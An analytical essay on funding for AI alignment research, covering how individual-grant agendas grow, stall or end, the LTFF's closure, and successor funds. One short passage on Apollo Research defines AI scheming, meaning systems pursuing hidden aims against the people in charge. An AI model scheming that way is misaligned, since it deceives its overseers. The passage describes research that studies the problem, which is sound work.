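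The LTFF paid Gunnar Zarncke to develop Byrnes's ideas, but by 2025 Arb Research listed him under AE Studio's "neglected approaches" rather than alongside Byrnes. He may still be using those ideas at AE Studio.

When Byrnes turned from neuroscience to alignment in 2025, he published excerpts from his neuroscience to-do list in case readers wanted to take up the questions. He had found them much easier than the alignment questions. Neuroscientists have already done plenty of relevant experiments, and a question about the brain certainly has an answer, whereas nobody can yet experiment on a brain-like AI. The neuroscience is therefore the part of his agenda that someone else could most easily continue, although few neuroscientists ask what the brain's reward function is.

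Several academics told Byrnes that they wanted to cite the introduction but could not, or would not, put forum posts in a bibliography. In 2025 Ash Dorsey did most of the work of turning the posts into a 200-page PDF, which Byrnes put on a preprint server. In a comment on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, he wrote that he sometimes considers peer review but always decides against it, and that he could not have entered the field without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

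He hopes his work will be useful to developers who are building a brain-like AI, reach the line of code for the reward function, and search the literature for one that will work. They could use what he had written even if he had stopped years earlier, but someone has to work out such a function first.

Between January and August 2026, Byrnes published nineteen posts on LessWrong, all as sole author. The longest, in July, was a set of notes on aligning AI through human-like social drives, the problem he had promised to work on that year. Four of the others mentioned large language models in their titles. The agenda was active, but it still consisted mostly of what Byrnes chose to write.

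The agenda may put people off joining because Byrnes guesses that the methods behind language models will level off before they reach his definition of general intelligence, while most of the field works on language models. He admitted in December 2025 that they had not levelled off yet. He also remarks that practically everyone in AI safety thinks many colleagues' projects would make the situation worse if they succeeded. Researchers who think that about an agenda will not volunteer to take it over.

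### Wentworth and natural abstractions

The LTFF gave John Wentworth $30,000 in November 2019. Habryka explained in *Long-Term Future Fund* that one of the main reasons was that several leading researchers had discussed the ideas Wentworth posted on the Alignment Forum. That summer he had also attended a programme at MIRI, where other researchers were excited by the directions he proposed. A second LTFF grant in April 2021 brought the total to $65,000. He expected to earn more than that in 2021 alone, so he must have had other income or another grant.

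The first grant was for a theory of abstraction for "embedded" agents, which are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent cannot model the whole world in full detail, so it has to work with summaries. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns which summaries it will arrive at.

His later work with David Lorell gives a more exact answer, in terms of what they call natural latents. Someone can learn the temperature of a gas in a box, for example, by measuring any large enough part of the gas. Once they know the temperature, measuring one part of the gas gives them no more information about a distant part. A natural latent is a summary that has both of these properties, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell have proved conditions under which two minds that make the same predictions but use different concepts must each have a counterpart of such a summary.

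Human values may not depend on concepts of this kind. Temperature is an easy case because the gas is uniform and physicists already know the right summary. There might be no concept of fairness that every capable mind would share.

Lorell is the one person who has clearly joined Wentworth in working on his theory. Others have examined it from outside, and in February 2023 Byrnes published a post explaining why he was not working on natural abstractions or three other well-known agendas.

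By late 2025, six years after the first grant, the agenda had become more precise and had gained one regular co-author.

### Kosoy and the learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's agenda has attracted more people and more funders. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers humans and the AI systems people would like to build, and defines what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. A developer could then in principle prove that a particular design would do what its user wants.

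Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's version of probability theory, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The agent picks the action whose expected payoff is highest under the worst distribution in the set for that action. Suppose a ticket costs $4.50 and pays $10 if a coin lands heads, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%. An agent that settles on 50% expects to receive $5 and buys the ticket. Kosoy's agent assumes the chance is 40%, expects $4, and declines. The full theory is much more complicated, but this caution allows guarantees about a world the agent only partly understands.

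The LTFF's two grants, of $100,000 each, went to Kosoy alone, and other funding paid for the additional people. Two of the agenda's four funders in 2025, ARIA and the UK's AI Security Institute, did not exist at the time of the first grant. Arb Research lists two people on the team besides Kosoy: Gergely Szűcs and a researcher who posts as Diffractor. Diffractor co-wrote the original introduction to infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy in 2020.

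Three people is a small gain after five years, but if Szűcs or Diffractor left, two people who know the mathematics would remain. This is true of few agendas that began on a stipend, and Kosoy's is among the hardest to learn. Byrnes, who assessed it in September 2021, is one of the few originators of another agenda to have studied it in public.

### Möhn's four years

Richard Möhn, a computer science graduate living in southern Japan, quit a part-time job in December 2018 to work on alignment, at about the time that Wentworth left his job. He had stopped by March 2020. He gave his account in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020), a LessWrong post to which he has since added several second thoughts.

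Paul Christiano paid Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn settled on $5,000 a month, half of what Christiano had advertised in 2017, so the total would be about $45,000. As a freelancer, he had to pay his own social insurance out of this and save for months without work.

Möhn worked on Christiano's agenda rather than one of his own. The agenda aimed to get trustworthy help from AI with questions too hard for one person. In its idealised form, a person answers a question by handing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Möhn had already improved a program of this kind for Ought, which had turned him down for a job, and he wrote a new one with funding from Christiano. He then drew up 23 possible projects and chose one on what happens when the human overseer fails in iterated distillation and amplification. In this proposal of Christiano's, an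 AI learns to imitate a person who has the AI's help, and the trainers repeat the process with the improved AI.

When the money ended, Möhn thought his results were not good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. The LTFF and the EA Foundation's fund both rejected his applications. He thought he knew too few people who could have vouched for him. He lived far from where alignment researchers gather, had missed the best opportunities to meet them, and, for family reasons, did not want to move. Wentworth had applied to the LTFF a few months earlier with several strong testimonials from researchers, some of whom Wentworth had met at the MIRI programme.

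In one awkward case, the LTFF turned down Möhn after helping to pay for the camp that had selected his project. AI Safety Camp had accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chosen his proposal for one of the teams, but he could not find money to live on from March to May. Habryka recorded that the LTFF gave the camp $29,000 in November 2019. The fund may have had good reasons to reject him, since judging a camp is different from judging one applicant, and Möhn did not complain about his treatment.

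He blamed himself for most of it, though his explanation changed over time. Two weeks after the post, he thought he should have spent 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning, which he had studied three times. By December 2020 he thought that learning through projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area, perhaps programming languages, which interested him more. Instead he had started from scratch each time. In May 2021 he added that staying in one area would also have helped him build relationships. These are his guesses about why funders said no, but they fit what the LTFF's managers wrote about relying on references and earlier work.

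Möhn's departure was a small loss to alignment research. The agenda was Christiano's, Möhn left his code and list of projects online, and nobody else's work yet depended on his.

He did not leave completely, either. From October 2020 to January 2021 he coordinated the applications for another AI Safety Camp. On LessWrong, *I'm leaving AI alignment* now appears with a line inviting readers to look up the projects "we're sponsoring" at Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor that receives and manages grants for people who have no charity of their own. The LTFF paid $121,575 through Ashgro for a year of Robert Miles's videos and other outreach, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' report on the fund's grants from May 2023 to March 2024. If the "we" includes Möhn, he now does the kind of administrative work for other grantees that used to take time from his own research.

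### Shimi and goal-directedness

Adam Shimi had hoped to find a precise definition of goal-directedness during his year on an LTFF grant, but his research stopped because he found a job. Such a definition would help researchers decide whether an AI system could pursue dangerous goals at all, instead of arguing about the word.

By 2022 Shimi was at Conjecture, an alignment company that had started with four people in late 2021. He ran Refine, its incubator for helping newcomers build original research agendas. Unlike MATS, Refine did not match each participant with a mentor, because it was meant to get away from existing agendas. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* quotes an earlier remark of his that people who set out in a direction nobody has tried mostly end up in the obvious one. His retrospective suggests that Refine did not achieve its aims, and by 2023 he had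 moved on to other projects.

Shimi had wanted a position at an organisation, so in that sense the grant succeeded. The study of goal-directedness seems to have ended with it. The 2025 catalogue has no heading for the subject, though "agent foundations" covers related questions. Evan Hubinger was the only collaborator listed in the LTFF's record of the grant, and his main interest was deceptive AI. The literature review that had impressed Gleave remains. It sorts the reasons people have given for studying goal-directedness and would still be a good place to start.

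Shimi had a grant for a one-person agenda, then moved on to Refine, a programme for creating more such agendas. If Refine had worked, it would have produced several new agendas, each dependent on one person with little experience.

### Hobbhahn and Apollo Research

ARM Fund's *Grants* lists a $30,103 award from the LTFF to Marius Hobbhahn for nine months of AI safety research, or about $3,300 a month. He was then a doctoral student at a Max Planck research school and did the work alongside his doctorate, so unlike Shimi he did not rely on the fund for both an institution and an income.

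Hobbhahn then co-founded Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they pursue their own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. Apollo has enough staff to continue a project after one person leaves.

The grant gave a doctoral student nine months to work in a new field, and he later started Apollo in that field. The ARM Fund's entry describes the work as independent research on AI safety and names no particular question, so it is impossible to tell how much of Apollo's programme, if any, came from those months.

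Hobbhahn, a former grantee, later became a regrantor on Manifund, deciding how to spend another donor's money. He intended to fund individuals working on scheming, but he gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley. He said this was outside his intended category but worth supporting. He was willing to put shared infrastructure first, but one donation is not enough to tell whether he had run short of good individual applicants.

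Some grantees joined companies that already had people working on the same subject. The LTFF gave Arthur Conmy $52,000 for six months of interpretability research with Neel Nanda, according to the ARM Fund. By 2025 Arb Research listed Conmy at Google DeepMind, along with Alex Turner, who had received $220,000 from the LTFF two years earlier for a year of research. Conmy's move carried the least risk for the research because Nanda, who had supervised it, already worked there.

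### Sparse autoencoders

Of these agendas, work on sparse autoencoders spread beyond its original grantees the fastest. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time explains little. A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger set of features and describes the model's activity using only a few of them at a time. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it in a version of its Claude model, which then mentioned the bridge in conversations about almost anything.

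The LTFF gave Logan Smith $40,000 for six months, with the recorded purpose of building language-model tools to help alignment researchers with feedback and writing. But Zhang and colleagues discuss his work as research on sparse autoencoders, and Linchuan Zhang, who wrote that part of their report, thought it quite similar to what Anthropic later published. The fund's loose conditions seem to have helped, because a stricter funder might have held Smith to building the tools.

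Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whom the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders, so that they could continue the work there, but he did not name them. He also considered the work on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, though he noted that he was not an expert.

After reading a draft, a senior figure in technical AI safety strongly disagreed with Zhang, arguing that Anthropic's work was much more valuable than the independents'. The two had come out at about the same time, but in the critic's view only Anthropic's gave enough evidence to convince other researchers that the method was worth extending. Zhang found this plausible but was not fully persuaded. If the critic is right, the grants deserve less credit, because the method would have spread without the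 independents and the grants mainly trained people whom Anthropic could hire.

On either view, the agenda did not depend on the grantees, because Anthropic had a salaried team working on the same idea at the same time. The LTFF responded by moderately raising its standard for interpretability grants, because it thought the area was less neglected, partly due to its own grantees' success, and it wanted to encourage work on other agendas.

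Research on steering models by changing their internal activity followed a similar course. In the same period the LTFF paid $40,000 for Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to rewrite their work on this for academics, having already published the main results on LessWrong. The money let them hire outside writers, and the fund hoped this would become a cheap way to get forum research into journals and conferences without taking up senior researchers' time. The fund's managers worried that better steering might also make AI products more profitable and speed up their development. By 2025 Arb Research estimated that 20 to 100 people were working on activation engineering, the wider field that includes this work.

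Both subjects suited this kind of growth. A newcomer can train a sparse autoencoder on a small public model and soon see whether the features make sense, whereas a newcomer to Kosoy's agenda must first spend months on the mathematics. Companies also wanted the results for their own reasons.

### The cases side by side

| Outcome | Person and subject | Individual grants | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
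| Still one or two people | Steven Byrnes, brain-like AGI safety | Beth Barnes and CEA's donor lottery, March 2021 to August 2022 | At Astera, publishing alone in August 2026 |
| Still one or two people | John Wentworth, natural abstractions | LTFF, $30,000 (2019) and $35,000 (2021) | Publishing with David Lorell in 2025 |
| Small team | Vanessa Kosoy, learning-theoretic agenda | LTFF, $100,000 (2020) and $100,000 (2023) | Three people and four funders in 2025 |
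| Stopped | Richard Möhn, on Christiano's agenda | Paul Christiano, nine months at about $5,000 (2019–20) | Left research in 2020; apparently at Ashgro |
| Stopped | Adam Shimi, goal-directedness | LTFF, $60,000 (2021) | Joined Conjecture; on other projects by 2023 |
| Moved into an organisation | Marius Hobbhahn, AI safety in general | LTFF, $30,103 | Runs Apollo Research |
| Moved into an organisation | Logan Smith and others, sparse autoencoders | LTFF, $40,000 to Smith | 50–100 people on the subject in 2025 |

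The table's cases were chosen to cover every outcome, so it cannot show how common each one is. It also favours people who became well known. In November 2019 the LTFF paid four individuals for alignment research: Wentworth, Joe Collman, Vojtěch Kovařík and Daniel Demski. Wentworth is the easiest to follow because his agenda has a name and he has written about his career. A random sample of that year's grantees would probably include more people who did one decent project and went on to something else.

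People who stop seldom explain why in public. Möhn did so at length, but his reasons may not be typical, because someone who left over illness, a dispute or a better salary has less incentive to write a post that others will find useful. Funders do not usually publish the reasons either.

The public records also have gaps. In the eleven months that Zhang and colleagues cover, 25 grantees asked for anonymity in the fund's reports and another 13 asked for no public report at all. Together they received about $1.3 million, and outsiders cannot trace what became of their work. Some may have had good reasons for privacy that also affected how their work turned out.

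The three agendas that lasted are also limited as evidence because Byrnes, Wentworth and Kosoy still direct them, so none has yet had to continue without its originator.

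## What happens when the grant or the fund ends

Byrnes, Wentworth and Kosoy all found more money when their first grants ran out. Many grantees have to find new funding every year, and even those whose research is going well can fail to get it because the funder is short of money or has closed. Since 2022, one large funder of alignment researchers has collapsed, and another has run short of money and then closed.

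### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose each renewal succeeds with probability r, independently of earlier renewals. An agenda that needs n renewals in a row then keeps its funding with probability rⁿ. A researcher on one-year grants who wants to spend six years on a question needs five renewals. If r is 0.8, the chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. On average, the researcher would have five years of funding before the first refusal.

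The 0.8 is only illustrative, and funders' published acceptance rates don't give a better number. The 50% that Bergal and colleagues reported for the LTFF covers both newcomers and people applying again. If r were 0.5, only 3% of agendas would get through five renewals. The renewal rate was probably higher than 50%, because the managers had already chosen those people once.

If everyone the LTFF funded earlier in 2022 had reapplied with an equally good application after it raised its standard, 28% would have been rejected. The chance of renewal, r, would then have been 0.72 for reasons unrelated to their work.

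Grant length and the number of funders matter as much as r. The figures below, which are also illustrative, vary these two factors and keep each funder's r at 0.8.

| Arrangement over six years | Chance of keeping the agenda funded |
|---|---|
| Six-month grants, one funder | 9% |
| One-year grants, one funder | 33% |
| Two-year grants, one funder | 64% |
| Three-year grants, one funder | 80% |
| One-year grants, two independent funders | 82% |
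| One-year grants, two funders with shared bad years | 55% |
| One-year grants, one funder, able to survive one refusal | 74% |

With two independent funders, the researcher loses all funding in a given year only if both refuse, which happens 4% of the time. In the row with shared bad years, neither funder has any money one year in ten, though each still pays 80% of the time overall. This removes more than half the benefit of the second funder. In the last row, the researcher can live on savings or a part-time job for one year and then apply again.

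Some of these figures are too optimistic, because a funder who commits money for three years will probably choose more carefully, which would lower r. In another way the formula is too pessimistic, because r differs between agendas. If half of them have an r of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average is still 0.8, but 44% get through five renewals.

The formula also counts every refusal as a loss, but some refusals are correct because the research is not working and the money would do more good elsewhere. A funder who renewed every grant would give agendas an r of 1 but would keep funding research that should stop.

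Some funders ease the end of their support. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2,960,000 over two years for Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. Of this, $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the part of its work outside LessWrong and new projects. An individual on a stipend has no staff to lay off but still has to pay rent, and may get no warning before the stipend ends.

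### The FTX Future Fund

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. Its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, opened in early 2022 under Nick Beckstead, who had once run the LTFF alone. Individuals could apply directly, and the fund also gave budgets to regrantors, who could recommend grants to researchers they knew.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned together and announced that they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had already promised. People who had left a job or turned one down because of such a promise had to find other money at once. Unlike researchers who are refused a renewal, they had no chance to plan, and the quality of their work had no effect on whether they lost the grant.

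They also had to look for funding at a bad time, because the LTFF was raising its standard just as more people were applying.

Some people who had already received their money also risked having to return it. In the United States, the estate of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments the company made before it failed, to repay the people it owes. Gifts are especially exposed because the company got nothing in exchange. A researcher could therefore face a demand to return a stipend already spent on living costs. Effective Ventures, the charity group that then included CEA and EA Funds, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022.

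The claims also affected researchers who had never taken money from FTX. Lightspeed Grants, a fast programme run by Lightcone, used about five evaluators and got most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. The programme was one of Kosoy's four funders in 2023, and it did not run again. According to an answer to the forum question *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, the work did not seem to pay well, and giving away millions of dollars did not combine well with "being sued by FTX". The round had taken $100,000 in payments to evaluators and around eight months of staff time.

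### The shortage of 2023

After FTX collapsed, the LTFF depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied a substantial part of its budget over the previous year and had covered all of EA Funds' operating costs. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, had also worked at Open Philanthropy since April 2021. A researcher with a grant from each therefore had two funders that were far from independent of each other.

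In 2023 the two organisations agreed to separate. They wanted small projects to rely less on a single funder, and people to feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Bergal would step down as chair. Open Philanthropy would give the LTFF two dollars for every dollar from other donors, for six months and up to $3.5 million, instead of a fixed sum.

In the short run, this left a large funding gap. The LTFF's managers thought they could spend $1 million a month on projects that met their standard. They expected about $120,000 a month from donors, which the matching money would raise to $360,000, leaving them $640,000 a month short.

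By 21 December, about four months after the appeal, the LTFF had used up the whole two-to-one match. Donors must therefore have given at least $1.75 million, more than twice what the managers had expected in six months. With the match, the fund raised at least $5.25 million, close to the $6 million the managers had wanted for the half-year. But nobody whose stipend ended that September could have known the money would come, and a person with a family might reasonably have taken a job in October.

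### Why the LTFF closed

The LTFF survived the shortage and closed less than three years later, while it still had money. EA Funds announced the closure and the launch of a successor on 11 August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, the LTFF's last head, gave the reasons and stressed that the other managers might not share all of them.

He and his colleagues had other work that they thought was more useful. This was almost inevitable at the LTFF, which had mostly relied on people who did research or ran organisations and spent a minority of their time on grants. Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers seldom learn enough about any one area to back a good idea that others look down on. He may well be right, but relying on part-time grantmakers meant that the people choosing the grants always had another job to go back to.

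The legal side also wore Parikh down. According to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, EA Funds had been due to merge into CEA on 1 July 2025 as their parent charity wound down. Most LTFF grants fitted within what CEA could do, but many of the ones that excited Parikh most did not fit easily, and he gave grants to individuals as an example. These took a disproportionate amount of time and created risk for CEA, and he noticed he was limiting what he would consider as a result. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

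He decided against handing the LTFF name to new managers because he saw the fund's record as "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", so a new team would have started with a reputation it had not earned.

The managers kept control of roughly three quarters of the remaining money, which was about $3.7 million, to spend on existing applicants and similar projects, and gave the rest to the successor. One reader approved but pointed out that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding, because the field is so small.

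Donors who had relied on the old managers made the same distinction between the two teams. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had been sending part of one of its own funds to the LTFF. Its researchers explain in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that their good opinion of the LTFF does not carry over to the new fund, which they will assess in early 2027. Until then, they will hold much of the money that donors give them from October 2026. They approached eight possible evaluators for 2026, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready.

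### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor has a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at another foundation. Parikh advises it. Individuals can apply at any time, and EA Funds says grants are usually $10,000 to $150,000. The managers plan to publish quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026, and have asked people to judge them by these reports.

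It began with only about $0.9 million from the LTFF. At the LTFF's lifetime average grant size of about $42,700, that would pay for about 21 grants, roughly the number the LTFF made each month in 2022 and early 2023. The managers hope to raise much more.

The new managers describe their fund as one for people starting something new, and they think the field has a greater shortage of organisations than of money or trained individuals. The published rules do not prevent someone in the fourth year of an agenda from applying to continue it, but such an application is probably a weaker fit than it was at the LTFF, where Hubinger wanted researchers with good records to have something like tenure.

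### Lightcone Commons

The larger replacement is a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in the summer of 2026. Several funders use it at once, and Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes how they share the cost of a grant. Evaluators read the applications and rank the projects in the order they would fund them. Each funder either makes their own ranking or assigns money to evaluators they trust. When two funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

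For example, suppose a researcher could use $150,000. A funder with $3 million to give would pay for the first $100,000 of it, and a funder with $1 million would pay for all of it. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone.

No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make. That should help unusual agendas, since a researcher needs only one evaluator with enough money behind them. The organisers also took on the legal work that had troubled Parikh. They look for a charity to sponsor an individual whose work counts as charitable, and a separate company can sign contracts with other recipients. The organisers could not promise to pay people in India or Russia.

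Habryka also tried to fix evaluators' pay. Evaluators get 2% of the money funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3%. If a round gave out $20 million entirely through evaluators, they would share $400,000, four times what Lightspeed paid its five evaluators.

The slow process is a problem for somebody whose stipend is about to end. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and the organisers promised recommendations by about 23 October and payment within another month. One reader calculated that applicants could wait two to five months for a decision, whereas applicants to the LTFF had typically waited about a month. Habryka replied that the average would be nearer two months and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027. Some individuals will also have budgets for immediate payments, which a later round can reimburse.

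By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided and published a report on them. No one has yet returned for a second grant, so how the platform treats renewals is still unknown.

Researchers can also try smaller sources. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. The average grant is about $15,000, enough for a few months of modest living costs. Some projects must have received more than one grant, though two regrantors may sometimes have paid at the same time.

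### Depending on a grantmaker

An agenda can depend on the judgement of a particular grantmaker as well as on its originator. Habryka backed Kosoy twice without fully understanding the mathematics, and backed Turner while doubting his direction. He had formed a view of them as researchers over several years. A new fund manager without that history could reasonably reject the same applications, because few people can explain Kosoy's theory and Turner's direction would look unpromising.

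Written reasons help, and the LTFF published more of them than most funders do. But a successor can read that Habryka trusted someone without sharing that trust. Parikh accepted this when he retired the name, and so did Giving What We Can when it declined to transfer its assessment.

A fund can continue after its managers leave. The AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, has over $10 million. The Meridian Institute managed it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, shows that the grants continued. The fund's backers were still there to keep it going, whereas donors to the LTFF had given largely because of who would be spending the money.

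Lightcone Commons spreads the judgement over more people. Its first evaluators included Habryka, Parikh, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. But Habryka is an evaluator and also chooses the others, except those whom funders bring. A researcher whom he rated highly at the LTFF has probably lost little from its closure. A researcher supported by Adam Gleave or Daniel Eth would have to find a new supporter, since neither was among the first evaluators.

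Despite the number of funders, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, accounted for roughly $15 million of the $24 million or so on Habryka's provisional list for the first round. Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on the others giving $10 million between them. If Moskovitz had withdrawn his $5 million, the others on the list would have given about $9.3 million, and Tallinn's share could have been lost too.

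Both men may also be exposed to a fall in the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that they are heavily invested in AI, as are the employees of AI companies who are expected to become large donors. He asks how likely it is that the leading companies will lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that such a fall might matter less than it seems, since slower AI progress would make safety funding less urgent, though researchers whose stipends ended would still lose that income.

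Kosoy had four funders in 2025, which is better protection than most people have, but the four are not independent of one another. Tallinn has been the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Coefficient Giving mostly gives away Moskovitz's money. The other two are both part of the British government.

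## Whether the funding is the cause

Some agendas would have depended on one person whoever paid for them, so the fact that work stops when a stipend runs out does not prove that individual grants caused the dependence. To show that they did, someone would have to compare agendas that differ only in their funding and find that those on individual grants attract fewer people.

### Other explanations

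Four other explanations would produce the same pattern even if the form of funding made no difference.

Companies and universities may refuse unusual agendas, which then end up on individual grants because nobody else will pay for them. Originators also choose where to apply. John Wentworth's guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, called the LTFF the best grantmaker for such research, so a reader with an unusual idea would probably have applied there first. Agendas that need enormous computing power go to companies instead, which can put dozens of people on them. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and Adam Gleave told Transformer that university computer science "is not structured to support that".

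The field may also have been too small to supply a second contributor to each agenda. This explanation was plausible in 2019, but Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, until getting in was nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. If a shortage of people had been the main obstacle, most small agendas should have grown. Sparse coding did, but Steven Byrnes's agenda, which is about the brain, did not. Newcomers who want to study language models don't join an agenda like his, so particular agendas may still be short of people.

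Some theoretical work takes years of study before anyone can contribute. If this is why agendas depend on one person, the dependence should be worst where the study is longest, regardless of who funds the work. The contrast between Vanessa Kosoy's mathematics and sparse autoencoders fits that prediction well. But short grants also do more harm where the study is longer. Two years of learning at Adam Shimi's rate of pay would cost $120,000, and few individual grants run for two years. A one-year grant could bring a second person into work on sparse autoencoders, but probably not into Kosoy's theory.

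Finally, some originators may prefer to work alone. This seems unlikely for Kosoy, Wentworth and Abram Demski, who have all taught MATS fellows, though someone can enjoy teaching for three months without wanting a permanent colleague.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Individual grants cause the dependence | An agenda gains people when it gets longer or larger funding |
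| Companies and universities refuse unusual agendas | The few unusual agendas they do accept depend on one person as often as those on grants |
| The field is too small | Dependence falls as the field grows, under every kind of funding |
| Joining takes years of study | Dependence follows the length of study, whoever pays |
| The originator prefers to work alone | The originator stays alone even with money to hire |

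Several of these explanations can be true at once. The refusals explain why unusual agendas end up on individual grants, but not why they would depend on one person. That would also require the work to be hard to learn, unattractive to newcomers, or chosen by people who like to work alone.

### How sorting alone could produce the pattern

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading a simple comparison could be. Suppose there are 100 agendas, 40 unusual and 60 mainstream. Person-bound agendas make up 80% of the unusual ones and 20% of the mainstream ones, regardless of who funds them. Individual grants go to 30 of the unusual agendas and 10 of the mainstream ones.

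| | On individual grants | On other funding |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 24 of 30 person-bound (80%) | 8 of 10 person-bound (80%) |
| Mainstream | 2 of 10 person-bound (20%) | 10 of 50 person-bound (20%) |
| All | 26 of 40 person-bound (65%) | 18 of 60 person-bound (30%) |

The risk in the bottom row is more than twice as high for individual grants because of which agendas entered each group, which is a selection effect. Moving an agenda from one column to the other would not change its risk.

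Unusual agendas make up 75% of agendas on individual grants and about 17% of the rest, a difference of 58 percentage points. They are also 60 points more likely than other agendas to be person-bound. Multiplying these differences gives the false effect of individual grants, a gap of 35 points. If funders ignored how unusual an agenda was, the gap would disappear, however much more likely unusual agendas were to be person-bound.

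If the grants also did some harm, the sorting would make it look larger. Suppose they raised the risk by 10 points for both kinds of agenda. The overall gap would then be 45 points, and attributing all of it to the funding would overstate the harm more than fourfold.

Comparing unusual agendas only with other unusual ones works if the agendas are labelled correctly. Suppose the funding still has no effect, but a reviewer mislabels one agenda in five at random. Among the agendas labelled unusual, about 75% of those on individual grants would be person-bound, against 47% of the rest. The gap appears because the reviewer has wrongly labelled ten mainstream agendas with other funding as unusual, but only two with individual grants. A reviewer could easily get a fifth of the cases wrong, because "unusual" is vague.

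Nobody has measured the real percentages, and the LTFF may have sorted less strongly than in the example. The ARM Fund's list of past grants includes $55,000 for computing at University College London and $195,000 to start Leap Laboratories, an interpretability organisation. Neither is work that only an eccentric would attempt. But the list contains only a dozen of the LTFF's several hundred grants, and a new fund looking for donors would probably display conventional ones.

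### Funding people who already have laboratories

The best-known test of funding people instead of projects comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, with those of scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI appoints scientists for long terms, lets them choose what to study, tolerates early failure, and rewards long-term success. NIH grants came with short review cycles, results specified in advance, and a poor chance of renewal for anyone whose project failed.

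HHMI appoints outstanding scientists, so a plain comparison would mostly measure how well it chooses them. The economists corrected for this in two ways, one of which was propensity-score weighting. This method estimates from each scientist's record how likely HHMI was to appoint them, then gives more weight to scientists in the comparison group who closely resemble the people HHMI chose. In one common version, a comparison scientist with an estimated 50% chance of appointment gets a weight of one, and one with a 10% chance gets a weight of one ninth.

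They also compared changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. In a made-up example, HHMI's scientists go from four important papers to seven while the others go from three to four. The estimated effect is two papers, because HHMI's scientists would probably have gained one anyway, as the others did. The method removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time.

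HHMI's scientists went on to produce high-impact articles at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. Their research also changed direction, in ways that suggested the programme had led them to explore new subjects.

The result is good evidence that long, flexible funding of people can work, but the method has gaps. Weighting can correct only for what appears in the records, so if HHMI's selectors noticed promise that had not yet produced papers, the later papers would look like an effect of the money. HHMI also offered freedom, time and patience together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. And Azoulay and colleagues measured what the scientists themselves published, not whether anyone else could have carried on their work.

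Still, HHMI's scientists ran laboratories with students and postdocs, who learned the work by doing it, so person-based funding doesn't have to leave the work without successors. HHMI's principle is close to Evan Hubinger's idea of tenure for good independent researchers, except that HHMI gave the freedom to people who already had a group.

HHMI's scientists used their greater freedom to take up new subjects, and an agenda can lose its originator this way without anyone changing jobs. Byrnes did something similar in 2025, when he put the neuroscience aside. A funder who wants one question answered might reasonably prefer a grant with deliverables, even if it produces fewer brilliant papers.

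### The same agenda under two kinds of funding

The most direct test would be to follow an agenda that stays the same while its funding changes. Byrnes's case comes closest, since he moved from a grant to four years of support from Astera and still publishes alone. So, at least in his case, short-term funding was not the main thing keeping others away. But Astera's money, like the grant, seems to pay for only one person, so his case does not show what would happen if someone offered to pay a second researcher.

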